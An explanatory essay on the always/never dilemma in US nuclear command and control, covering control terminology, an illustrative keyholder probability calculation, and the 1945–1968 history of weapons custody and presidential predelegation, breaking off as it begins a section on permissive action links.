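# The Always/Never Dilemma in Nuclear Command and Control

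## What the always/never dilemma is

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, rules, devices and communication links through which a state manages its nuclear weapons, including any use of them. Its designers must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never launch or detonate otherwise. Most steps that serve one requirement make the other harder to meet. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave this conflict its usual name, the always/never dilemma, and described it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over the US arsenal. Officials use a similar phrase, the "always/never rule", which appears in a footnote in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the US stockpile.

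The demand for "always" comes from deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that an adversary has a powerful reason to strike first, and early in a crisis, if it believes a clever first strike could leave the US arsenal unusable. Doubts about the arsenal may therefore make an attack more likely. To prevent such doubts, the United States spends enormous sums on robust communications and trains every level of command to offer the president a workable option even after a devastating attack.

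The demand for "never" comes from the size of the potential harm. Feaver reasoned that even one detonation would be terrible in itself and might also start an escalation that threatens civilization. In November 1973, President Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could go into his office, pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead (Lewis and Tertrais, *The Finger on the Button*, 2019). Armies tolerate some accidents and disobedience with their other weapons, but the rate they accept there is too high for weapons that can kill on this scale.

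Scott Sagan, another political scientist, restated the two demands in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". They wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted the same commands never to have a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan judged that the Cold War commands had done worse than people knew at the time, though better than anyone had reason to expect, and he attributed the problems to the inherent limits of organizational safety rather than to incompetence. Feaver told the senators that no single optimal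 solution exists, that the right balance shifts with technology and the strategic situation, and that nobody should treat the problem as solved.

### Control, authority and ability

Each demand has a technical term. Positive control is the assurance that crews will use the weapons when the proper authority orders it. Negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them without that authority, whether through accident, theft or disobedience. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) follows this usage, but other writers do not. When the Department of Defense undertakes to keep weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", it is referring to restraint, meaning that custodians never lose possession of the weapons. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, remarks that the terms are hardly intuitive and have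 acquired several meanings.

Authority is also distinct from ability. Authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, while ability is the physical means, including any codes, to carry out the order. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write in *Pressing the Button* that "authority is not the same thing as ability," and in most nuclear states, perhaps all of them, authority sits at a much higher level than ability. For example, a president has the right to order a strike, but launch crews, who lack that right, operate the missiles.

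Codes connect the two, and they come in two kinds. An authorization code, which Lewis and Tertrais call an authentication code, proves that an order comes from the lawful authority. An enabling code unlocks the weapon or its launcher. A crew waiting only for an authorization code is physically able to fire without it, though training and conscience restrain the crew. A crew that lacks an enabling code cannot fire at all, which prevents an unauthorized launch but also blocks one the president has ordered if the message carrying the code never arrives.

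States also divide the ability to use nuclear weapons among several people. Under a two-person rule, two people must act together at some step, for instance by making simultaneous movements or entering separate parts of a code. In some versions, orders for launchers and orders for warheads go through separate chains of command.

Feaver uses the same distinction to classify whole systems. Under assertive control, the leadership keeps the ability to fire the weapons, while under delegative control it gives that ability to commanders in the field. Feaver explains a state's choice between the two by its vulnerability to attack and the relations between its civilians and officers. Narang's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) describes what happens in each system when communications break down. An assertive system "fails safe", because the weapons stay inert without word from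 the centre. A delegative system "fails deadly", because the people holding the weapons can still fire them. Feaver and Narang both use a third term, "fail impotent", for a force that cannot strike when its leaders need it to. Whether a locked missile cut off from a destroyed capital has failed safe or failed impotent depends on whether the person judging it feared a rogue crew or was counting on retaliation.

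Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes a trade-off between fast response and close control. Leaders who let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons can answer an attack faster, but they also remove layers of authorization, which makes unwanted use more likely. Leaders who insist on close oversight reduce that risk but slow the response, which exposes the arsenal to pre-emption and to decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the people entitled to order retaliation. Few states keep the same balance between the two at all times. Narang argues that every state gives people in the field the ability to use nuclear weapons at some stage, because someone there must eventually be able to fire, so it is more useful to ask when a state does this than whether it does.

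### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a demand that turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Early in the nuclear age, US policymakers wanted civilians to control nuclear weapons far more closely than they controlled conventional forces. This demand overlaps with "never", since both keep officers from firing on their own initiative, but it also restricts the authority that leaders can delegate. A general who holds usable weapons and has lawful permission to fire them if contact with the capital is lost would break no rule by firing, but the elected leadership would have given up the decision it most wanted to keep.

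The general's permission is an example of predelegation, in which named commanders are given permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It protects the ability to retaliate after a decapitation strike and costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive every conceivable attack. For it to work, however, the commander must have everything required to issue a valid order, and no coded lock can prevent the order from being carried out. Feaver and Geers reason that such a commander could therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Predelegation thus favours "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control.

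Feaver and Geers also present the argument that predelegation, in principle, reinforces civilian control. The president sets the conditions as tightly as he or she likes, keeps the legal authority, and can take the decision back once communications return. This argument depends heavily on commanders honouring the terms with complete integrity and on politicians understanding what they have signed. Feaver and Geers expect political leaders and officers to develop different understandings of the doctrine over time.

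Strict civilian control has its own risks. Bruce Blair, in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, credited the US launch procedure with concentrating authority in the presidency and taking it out of military hands. But a decapitating strike could kill a sole decision-maker, and that person might also make the wrong decision. At congressional hearings in 1976, the scholar George Quester asked whether the country could control a president more tightly without weakening deterrence or loosening its control of the military. Lewis and Tertrais, who quote him, answer with a qualified yes.

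### Four failures

"Never" covers several different events, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Together with the failure of "always", they make four.

A failed order is a proper order that nobody carries out because the message does not arrive, the crew cannot validate it, or the equipment breaks. US Strategic Command has a measure for part of this risk. Its 2020 testing instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid Emergency Action Message (the coded order to use nuclear weapons) and then do everything necessary to commit the weapon.

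An accident is a launch or detonation that nobody intended. Arceneaux uses Feaver's list of causes, "sloppy handling, faulty design, or some other cause". Much of the protection is built into the weapon. Sensing devices keep a US warhead from detonating unless it goes through the exact sequence of physical effects that occurs in a real delivery, such as spin and changes in altitude. For the period before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the Department of Defense limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in a crash, fire or other abnormal event. The department also warns that safety and reliability are different. Reliability engineers ask what has to function, while safety engineers ask how things fail and prefer passive protections that need no human intervention.

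Unauthorized use is deliberate, and Arceneaux distinguishes two motives for it. Someone may subvert the chain of command for their own ends, or a field commander in a crisis may fire to avoid defeat. Feaver treats use by thieves or other outsiders separately, as third-party use, but for most practical purposes it also counts as unauthorized use.

A mistaken order comes from the lawful authority with the correct codes, but it rests on a false warning or bad judgement. The APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a set of documents on internal safety reviews in nuclear-armed states, lists mistaken use, including use after a false warning of attack, alongside unauthorized and inadvertent use. Paul Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, has pointed out that mistaken use receives little attention. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) argues that an authorized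 decision must also be legitimate, rational and well informed. Yet most of the engineering effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Davis cites Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

Locks deal with only part of this list. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It obstructs a thief or a rogue crew, but Narang notes that experts have always acknowledged that PALs delay use and cannot rule it out. In a fire or a crash, the main protection comes from the sensing devices and the barriers around the firing circuit. A PAL doesn't protect against a mistaken order, because the people who send the order also send the code, and it adds one more thing that can go wrong when a crew carries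 out a proper order.

The official safety standards have the same gap. An older edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3150.02 requires measures against deliberate arming or launch, except when "directed by competent authority". A mistaken presidential order falls under that exception. Lewis and Tertrais take seriously the possibility that someone lower in the chain of command would refuse to carry out a strike ordered unexpectedly in peacetime. During a crisis, they think, the chain of command might carry out even a completely irrational order.

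Feaver divided the system into hardware (the locks), software (the rules about who holds the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and told the senators that wetware matters most and hardware least. Past reviews found faulty rules and habits more often than faulty devices. He also described a "paradox of control," in which tighter restrictions give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that their leaders may not know about or fully understand.

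### A worked example with several keyholders

How strict is the conflict between "always" and "never"? A small calculation helps. It is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of n keyholders must agree before an action happens. Suppose that in a crisis each keyholder is unreachable with probability 0.1. In a separate calculation, suppose that each is captured with probability 0.01, where "captured" means that an enemy or a plotter controls what that person does with the key. Assume for now that what happens to one keyholder has no bearing on what happens to the others. The chance that some event of probability p befalls at least m of the n keyholders is then the binomial sum

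P(at least m of n) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. A false order goes out if at least k keyholders are captured, so m = k and p = 0.01. A proper order fails if fewer than k can be reached, which happens when at least n − k + 1 are unreachable, so m = n − k + 1 and p = 0.1.

For a 2-of-3 rule, the chance of a failed order is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The chance of a false order is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

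| Rule | Proper order fails | False order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |

With two keyholders, the dilemma is that reducing one kind of error increases the other. Compared with a single keyholder, requiring both to agree cuts false orders a hundredfold but nearly doubles failures, while accepting either one cuts failures tenfold but nearly doubles false orders. The 2-of-3 rule improves on the single keyholder in both respects, cutting failures by almost three quarters and false orders by a factor of more than thirty. A 3-of-5 rule does better still, with a failure probability of about 0.009 and a false-order probability of about 0.00001.

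The improvement comes from adding keyholders. When their number is fixed, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With three keyholders, a 1-of-3 rule gives a 0.001 probability of a failed order and a 0.03 probability of a false one, while a 3-of-3 rule gives probabilities of 0.271 and 0.000001. Intermediate thresholds work because each keyholder is much more likely to be reachable and loyal than not.

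Requiring more people takes more time. A crew under a 2-of-3 rule must wait for a second valid answer and check it, and the keyholders may well want to talk to each other first. Feaver considers extra time for deliberation one of the best things a reform can provide, but he warns that a reform that leaves the arsenal unusable in a crisis could make nuclear war more likely. When a missile attack leaves less than half an hour to respond, a seemingly trivial delay can cause an order to fail.

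The weaker assumption is that the keyholders fail independently. A common cause is one event, flaw or pressure that defeats several safeguards at once. If there is a 0.005 probability that a coup, or a flaw in shared equipment, compromises all three keyholders together, the chance of a false order under the 2-of-3 rule becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003, or about 0.0053, nearly eighteen times what it was. Almost all of the remaining risk now comes from the shared event. For a lone keyholder exposed to the same event, the chance would be about 0.015, which is less than three times the risk with three keyholders. Without the shared event, it was more than thirty times the risk. Even requiring all three keyholders to agree could not bring the chance below 0.005 if the event compromises all of them.

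The same thing happens on the "always" side. If a single strike has a 0.05 chance of cutting off all three keyholders, the chance that an order fails under the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.028 to about 0.077. A decapitation strike is this sort of event, and an enemy would choose it for that reason. The assumption that keyholders fail independently is therefore least reliable in the attack that the system exists to deter.

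Modern US requirements call for two independent stronglinks in each firing set. A stronglink is a switch that blocks electrical energy until it receives one particular pattern of pulses. One responds to a signal that a person must enter, and the other typically responds to the weapon's flight along its expected path. Because the two differ, a flaw that defeats one should leave the other working. Keyholders are harder to keep independent. They may share a building, a telephone network or a patron, and the work-arounds Feaver describes can undo a separation that the rules require. Two officers who keep their codes in one safe for convenience, for example, are in effect a single keyholder. Davis wants planners to care less about cost-effectiveness and more about redundancy and avoiding common-mode failures, the engineers' term for this problem.

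The calculation only partly covers mistaken orders. Several keyholders who weigh the evidence separately may catch an error that one would miss, but if they all see the same false warning, that warning is a common cause of failure. Keyholders who are free to refuse a mistaken order can also refuse a proper one, and a keyholder who does so counts as unreachable in the calculation. The conflict between "always" and "never" is thus a strong tendency rather than a strict law. A state can improve on both by adding keyholders and choosing a sensible threshold, provided it has the extra time this requires and the keyholders do not all fail together.

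## Who held the bombs and who could order their use, 1945 to 1968

The United States first dealt with the dilemma by keeping nuclear weapons out of military hands. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission made and kept the country's bombs. The president could direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but otherwise the services that would have to drop the bombs had none. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that supporters of the act feared a military nuclear complex would lead to an unthinking arms race and pre-empt democracy.

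The arrangement favoured "never", and at first it sacrificed little readiness because there was hardly an arsenal to keep ready. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret internal study, reports that in April 1947 President Harry Truman was shocked to learn that the stockpile held about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and that there were no competent teams to assemble them. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to launch.

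By 1948 the services were pressing for custody of the bombs. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran their joint nuclear weapons organization, drafted the argument. He wrote that authority should run "straight and clean" from the commander-in-chief to the units that would fight, because divided control can create confusion that keeps anyone from acting. He also argued that crews needed experience handling the weapons they would rely on. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sided with Bradbury. Wellerstein finds another motive in Lilienthal's journals, his belief that the military was far too eager to use the bomb.

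Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of the bombs on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the general world situation. He had already ordered B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

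Civilian custody was always weaker in practice than in law. At one storage depot, Site Baker, 11 commission employees worked in 1950 alongside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. Service technicians already inspected and maintained the weapons under civilian supervision. The civilians could hardly have stopped the garrison from taking the bombs, so their control depended mostly on the troops' obedience. The barrier became stronger when the services began to move bombs abroad without their cores, because distance then separated the two.

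### How the cores caught up with the bombs

Early bombs came in two parts. The core, or capsule, contained the plutonium or uranium, and the non-nuclear assembly consisted of the casing, explosives and electronics. In 1950 Truman let the military store assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers while the commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to fly out once the president approved. A stolen assembly would not have been a working atomic bomb, but the separation also meant that a core had to be flown overseas before the president could use a bomb stored there.

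The cores followed over the next four years. In April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of a small number, which went to Guam in June. Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, had expected to advise on any transfer but found that the president had already decided. In September 1952 Truman accepted that the Department of Defense should hold all weapons stored abroad and as many at home as readiness required. In June 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, let the military send cores to sites where the United States could decide alone, in numbers sufficient to match the assemblies there. In December 1954 he approved wide dispersal to bases at home and overseas.

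The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that in a war, broken communications, transport problems and enemy action would delay bringing the bombs and their cores together. Commanders planned to use most of their weapons within the first few days. Dispersal served the "always" goal by reducing such delays and by making the stockpile harder to destroy in a single attack.

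Eisenhower kept a civilian check on the largest weapons a little longer. In August 1955 he ruled that bombs above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the commission's custody even on military bases. A small civilian detachment at each base looked after the capsules, and nobody could insert one unless the custodian approved and was present. According to the Department of Defense history, technicians had to put the capsule into its insertion mechanism before they loaded the bomb onto the aircraft. If they loaded the bomb early in a crisis, they had to unload it to add the capsule. A crew that took off with an incomplete bomb to escape an attack had to land again before it could strike.

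A practice alert in June 1955 also exposed serious delays in the emergency procedure for handing over weapons, so in April 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer. Once any of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, every finished weapon still in civilian custody would pass to the military without a further order from the president. This would give the military the ability to use the weapons, but the Department of Defense (1956) had assured Eisenhower in a letter that the transfer "does not in any way imply authority to use" them. From February 1957 military officers stood in for the civilian custodians at the dispersed sites, and in February 1959 Eisenhower transferred custody of every dispersed weapon to the Department of Defense.

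New sealed-pit designs also ended the physical separation of core and bomb by making the core a permanent part of the weapon. Americans who guarded such weapons for allied forces could still hold back the arming plug, a small part the weapon needed to detonate. Officials judged that removing any vital part from the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe would delay a launch too much, so they relied on an American custodian's control of the launch. Coded locks, which engineers began to put into weapons in the 1960s, restored some of the barrier that separate storage had provided.

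When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the country had about 1,000 bombs, and the commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had some 18,000, and the military held 90 percent. Wellerstein stresses that this shift came from many small decisions rather than a single one, as the Cold War intensified, later commissioners fought less hard for custody, and bombs became sturdier and more closely tied to the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. He also warns against blaming the technology, because designers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had still been the priority.

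At a White House meeting on 19 December 1958, Eisenhower remarked on an increasing lack of control over the weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal lessened control, but said that weapons stored far from their commanders might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the next round of dispersal at the same meeting.

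### Eisenhower's permission in advance

By then Eisenhower was also well on the way to giving commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. A March 1956 statement of basic national security policy, reproduced on the documentary website The President and the Bomb, had made this possible. Under it, the weapons would be used as the president authorized, and a sentence added at the end allowed for authorization "given in advance".

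The first use of nuclear weapons that Eisenhower approved in advance was for air defence. On 18 April 1956 he gave permission to use them, under stated conditions, against air attack on the United States, its territories and its coastal air defence zones. The targets would be enemy aircraft, and the defenders would have little time to ask for approval.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader document, the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons". James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, listed its additions in a 1958 analysis, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. They allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against an attack from the sea, in defence of US forces abroad or in international waters, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Before the authorization could take effect, the Department of Defense had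 to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve them. That took until late 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960.

The "Authorizing Commanders" who received the authority were heads of the largest US commands. They included the commanders of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The 1957 authorization allowed commanders at lower levels to hold the authority "where necessary and appropriate", but none below the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces.

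The draft that Lay analysed defined a qualifying attack as a "major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat to the security of the United States or to major US forces. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (William Burr, 2001) lists the examples in the final text: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air or missile attack on a major US force, a major assault on an area abroad that major US forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States.

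Some of these attacks could be conventional. At the December 1958 meeting, Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, told him that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy US forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war, according to Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtains declassified records.

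Commanders could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. That phrase, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covers cases where nobody can reach the president and cases where somebody could, but only after it was too late. The rule for retaliation against an enemy's homeland was narrower. The president would give the order unless immediate communications had become impossible, and the commander needed authenticated evidence that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred.

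The permission was also "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or whoever was acting in the president's place. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains an order to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, so that the limit could still apply after takeoff. Missiles could not be recalled. Commanders who wanted to fire from allied soil also had to respect any agreement with the host government.

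McGeorge Bundy (1964), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarized the system in terms of four emergencies. He was describing the version that President Lyndon Johnson approved in 1964, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
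| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

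The difference between the first two rows and the last two reflects Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use a nuclear weapon was "a very much less serious matter" when the weapon would hit only military forces.

### Doubts about the wording

Eisenhower spent two years narrowing the instructions. In June 1958, according to Burr, he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that a rapid response might require "greater delegation". At the December meeting he imagined an enemy submarine putting two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and wondered whether the commander would then decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also recalled the 1937 sinking of the US gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy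 secretary of defense, assured him that the paper contained only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions for the president to approve. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study instead of signing it that day.

According to the National Security Archive's reading of the same record, he also insisted that senior commanders not pass their authority to subordinates, such as the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, that the language must not give the Pentagon and the commanders "license". He asked Gates to meet the commanders in person so that all were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of their authority.

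Lay had found other weaknesses in the 1958 draft. It treated a single submarine trying to slip into a major US harbour as an attack. Commanders could presume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc or China, though in a Middle Eastern war it might not. They could also strike "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside enemy territory, which with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation described as defence. By December the draft addressed part of this last problem. It let commanders defending forces abroad pursue the attackers across borders, but not into the Soviet Union unless the United States was itself under attack.

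Eisenhower kept the instructions strictly secret. He ordered only three copies of the amended draft, and each commander was to receive a single sealed copy of his own instructions. He expected six or seven people to read them and to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles still feared that the instructions would leak, and that allied governments would then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or try to expel US forces. The instructions stayed secret for more than twenty years. In 1976 Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral who had helped to run US nuclear targeting, told Congress that he seriously doubted that Eisenhower had delegated any such authority. A historian's article revealed the instructions in 1983, and the text itself appeared, with gaps, in 2001.

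### Lost contact in the Pacific

The weakest point in the scheme was the test for whether war had begun. The Atlantic commander's instructions, which survive only in part, required him to try every available means of communication to find out if an attack had occurred. Only after establishing that communications were impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States." This requirement was meant as a restraint, but it also made silence count as evidence of attack. A total failure of communications could therefore both remove the president from the decision and help persuade the commander that war had started. The released text does not show what other evidence he needed.

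Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command and control for the Pentagon around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, calls the loss of communications with Washington "a daily occurrence in the Pacific" in a passage reprinted in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*. He wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that for part of every day Admiral Harry Felt, the commander-in-chief in the Pacific, therefore held Eisenhower's authority to use nuclear weapons. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii also regularly lost contact with ships and bases in the western Pacific, and by Ellsberg's account Felt had passed the authority on to the commanders below him for when that happened.

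Ellsberg had told part of this story forty years earlier. The Press, in *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), reported his account of a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action". Ellsberg also said he had seen an authorization for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting.

Declassified records have since confirmed Ellsberg's central claim, that Eisenhower delegated authority to his top commanders, which even an admiral with Miller's experience had doubted. The claim that Felt delegated it further still rests on Ellsberg's testimony. Ellsberg had copied many nuclear documents, but The National recounts that they were lost in a landslide during a tropical storm in 1971, and according to the History News Network he wrote the book from memory, interviews and records released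 later. His account of Felt is plausible because the 1957 authorization mentioned commanders of numbered fleets, so an admiral might have thought he was within its terms, even if Eisenhower wanted to approve each such step. The major at Kunsan ranked far below those commanders, and Ellsberg reports only what the major believed he could do. For safety, though, an officer's mistaken belief that he may fire matters nearly as much as real permission.

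Frequent outages multiply a small risk. Suppose a commander misreads one outage in 100,000 as the start of a war, a figure invented for illustration. The annual chance of a disaster is then 1 in 100,000 with one outage a year, but about 1 in 274 with one a day.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the response without a president

President John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Within days Bundy, his national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place. They were therefore in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*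 (1998).

In January 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told colleagues that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He reasoned that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions, by then codenamed Furtherance, and Johnson did so on 26 March.

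The new version left some doubt about who counted as the president. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, quotes notes of a briefing for Johnson that month. According to the notes, if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would decide, and without a vice president "the power is in McNamara's hands." The country had no vice president in 1964, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. But Johnson's advisers evidently had in mind a military chain of command running from the president to the secretary of defense.

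Furtherance also prescribed a very large response. General Andrew Goodpaster, then at the Joint Staff, explained in March 1964 that retaliation against the "Sino-Soviet" enemy meant striking every communist country allied with Moscow or Beijing, excluding only Yugoslavia. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) contrasts this with the main war plan of the time, which let a president withhold strikes on China or on particular countries in Eastern Europe. A commander acting for a dead president had less freedom to spare uninvolved countries than the president would have had. Bundy's summary six months later named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, which suggests that even the White House did not clearly understand what it had approved.

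Johnson publicly denied that the arrangement existed. During the 1964 election campaign, his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled their use. Six days later, Bundy advised him that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". Bundy urged him to acknowledge that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies", but Johnson did not correct the record.

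President Johnson changed the instructions to commanders in his last months in office. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records three revisions that Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford brought him on 14 October 1968, during talks on Vietnam. Under the existing orders, if the president had been killed or could not be found, commanders were to answer an attack on the United States with a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The first revision allowed them to strike only one of the two countries and to limit the response, since the attack might be small or accidental. The second required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third added a separate document to their instructions, a guide to US agreements with allies on nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and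 said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revisions the next day.

Accounts differ on how loose the old orders were. Burr takes the notes to mean that commanders would have launched the full nuclear response even after a conventional or accidental attack. According to the National Security Archive's later account, they first had to confirm nuclear detonations on US territory. Clifford's second revision shows that the plan called for some nuclear response to a conventional attack, but it doesn't show that this was the full response. The 1964 text could settle the matter, but the only released version is mostly blacked out.

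### The case for predelegation and Roman's question

The argument for predelegation is that it protects against decapitation. If six or seven commanders in different places can also order retaliation, an enemy gains little by killing the leader, because it would have to silence all of them at the same time. Ellsberg was alarmed by the details but accepted this argument. An Arms Control Association review quotes him as writing that without delegation outside Washington "there would be no real basis for nuclear deterrence". In the earlier calculation, predelegation works like a 1-of-n rule that takes effect when the president can no longer give orders. It makes a failed order much less likely but adds several more places where a false order could start.

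Ellsberg also saw a paradox in keeping predelegation secret. Predelegation discourages an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knows or suspects it exists. Secret predelegation still made retaliation more likely after such an attack, but it did less to prevent one, and the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized launch remained the same. The secrecy did protect the presidents' public claim to sole control and their relations with allies.

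The political scientist Peter Roman asked why civilian leaders gave up some of their control over such a grave matter and "accepted increased dangers". Burr's explanation is that Eisenhower trusted his top commanders not to exceed their instructions, and believed that Soviet leaders would not knowingly choose their own destruction, so the emergency would probably never arise. Civilians outside the Pentagon also accepted predelegation. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), Gerard Smith and Robert Bowie advised Dulles to accept it for Strategic Air Command. His department noted the political advantage of keeping control with the president, but Dulles did not press the point.

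These reasons fit Eisenhower better than the presidents who followed him. Kennedy kept the policy despite Bundy's warning, and Johnson kept it even though McNamara, his secretary of defense, had called it contrary to the national interest. No declassified record explains why McNamara changed his advice. The most likely reason is that nobody could yet offer another way to guarantee retaliation if Washington were destroyed, but that is an inference, and Burr left Roman's question open.

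Much of the record is still secret. A government appeals panel released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001 but withheld parts of them, apparently because the Department of Defense objected that some of the text related to war plans still in effect. Whole pages are missing from the versions sent to individual commanders, including the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, which concerns the theatre where a conventional war was most likely to turn nuclear. The 1968 instructions reached the Nixon administration, but the available papers do not show whether Nixon changed them. Bruce Blair, a political scientist and former missile officer, concluded that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. He wrote in 2020 that President Bill Clinton had quietly rolled it back around 1993 but left the codes in military custody. No public document establishes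 whether any US commander holds predelegated authority today.

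## Locks inside the weapon: permissive action links since 1960

By 1960, some US nuclear bombs in Europe were mounted on other countries' aircraft. US law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons. Congress had loosened the law in 1958 to allow closer cooperation with allies, and officials had given the impression that the warheads would stay separate, under American lock and key, until an enemy attacked. Within months, the Department of Defense had mounted some of them on allied weapons, according to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*.

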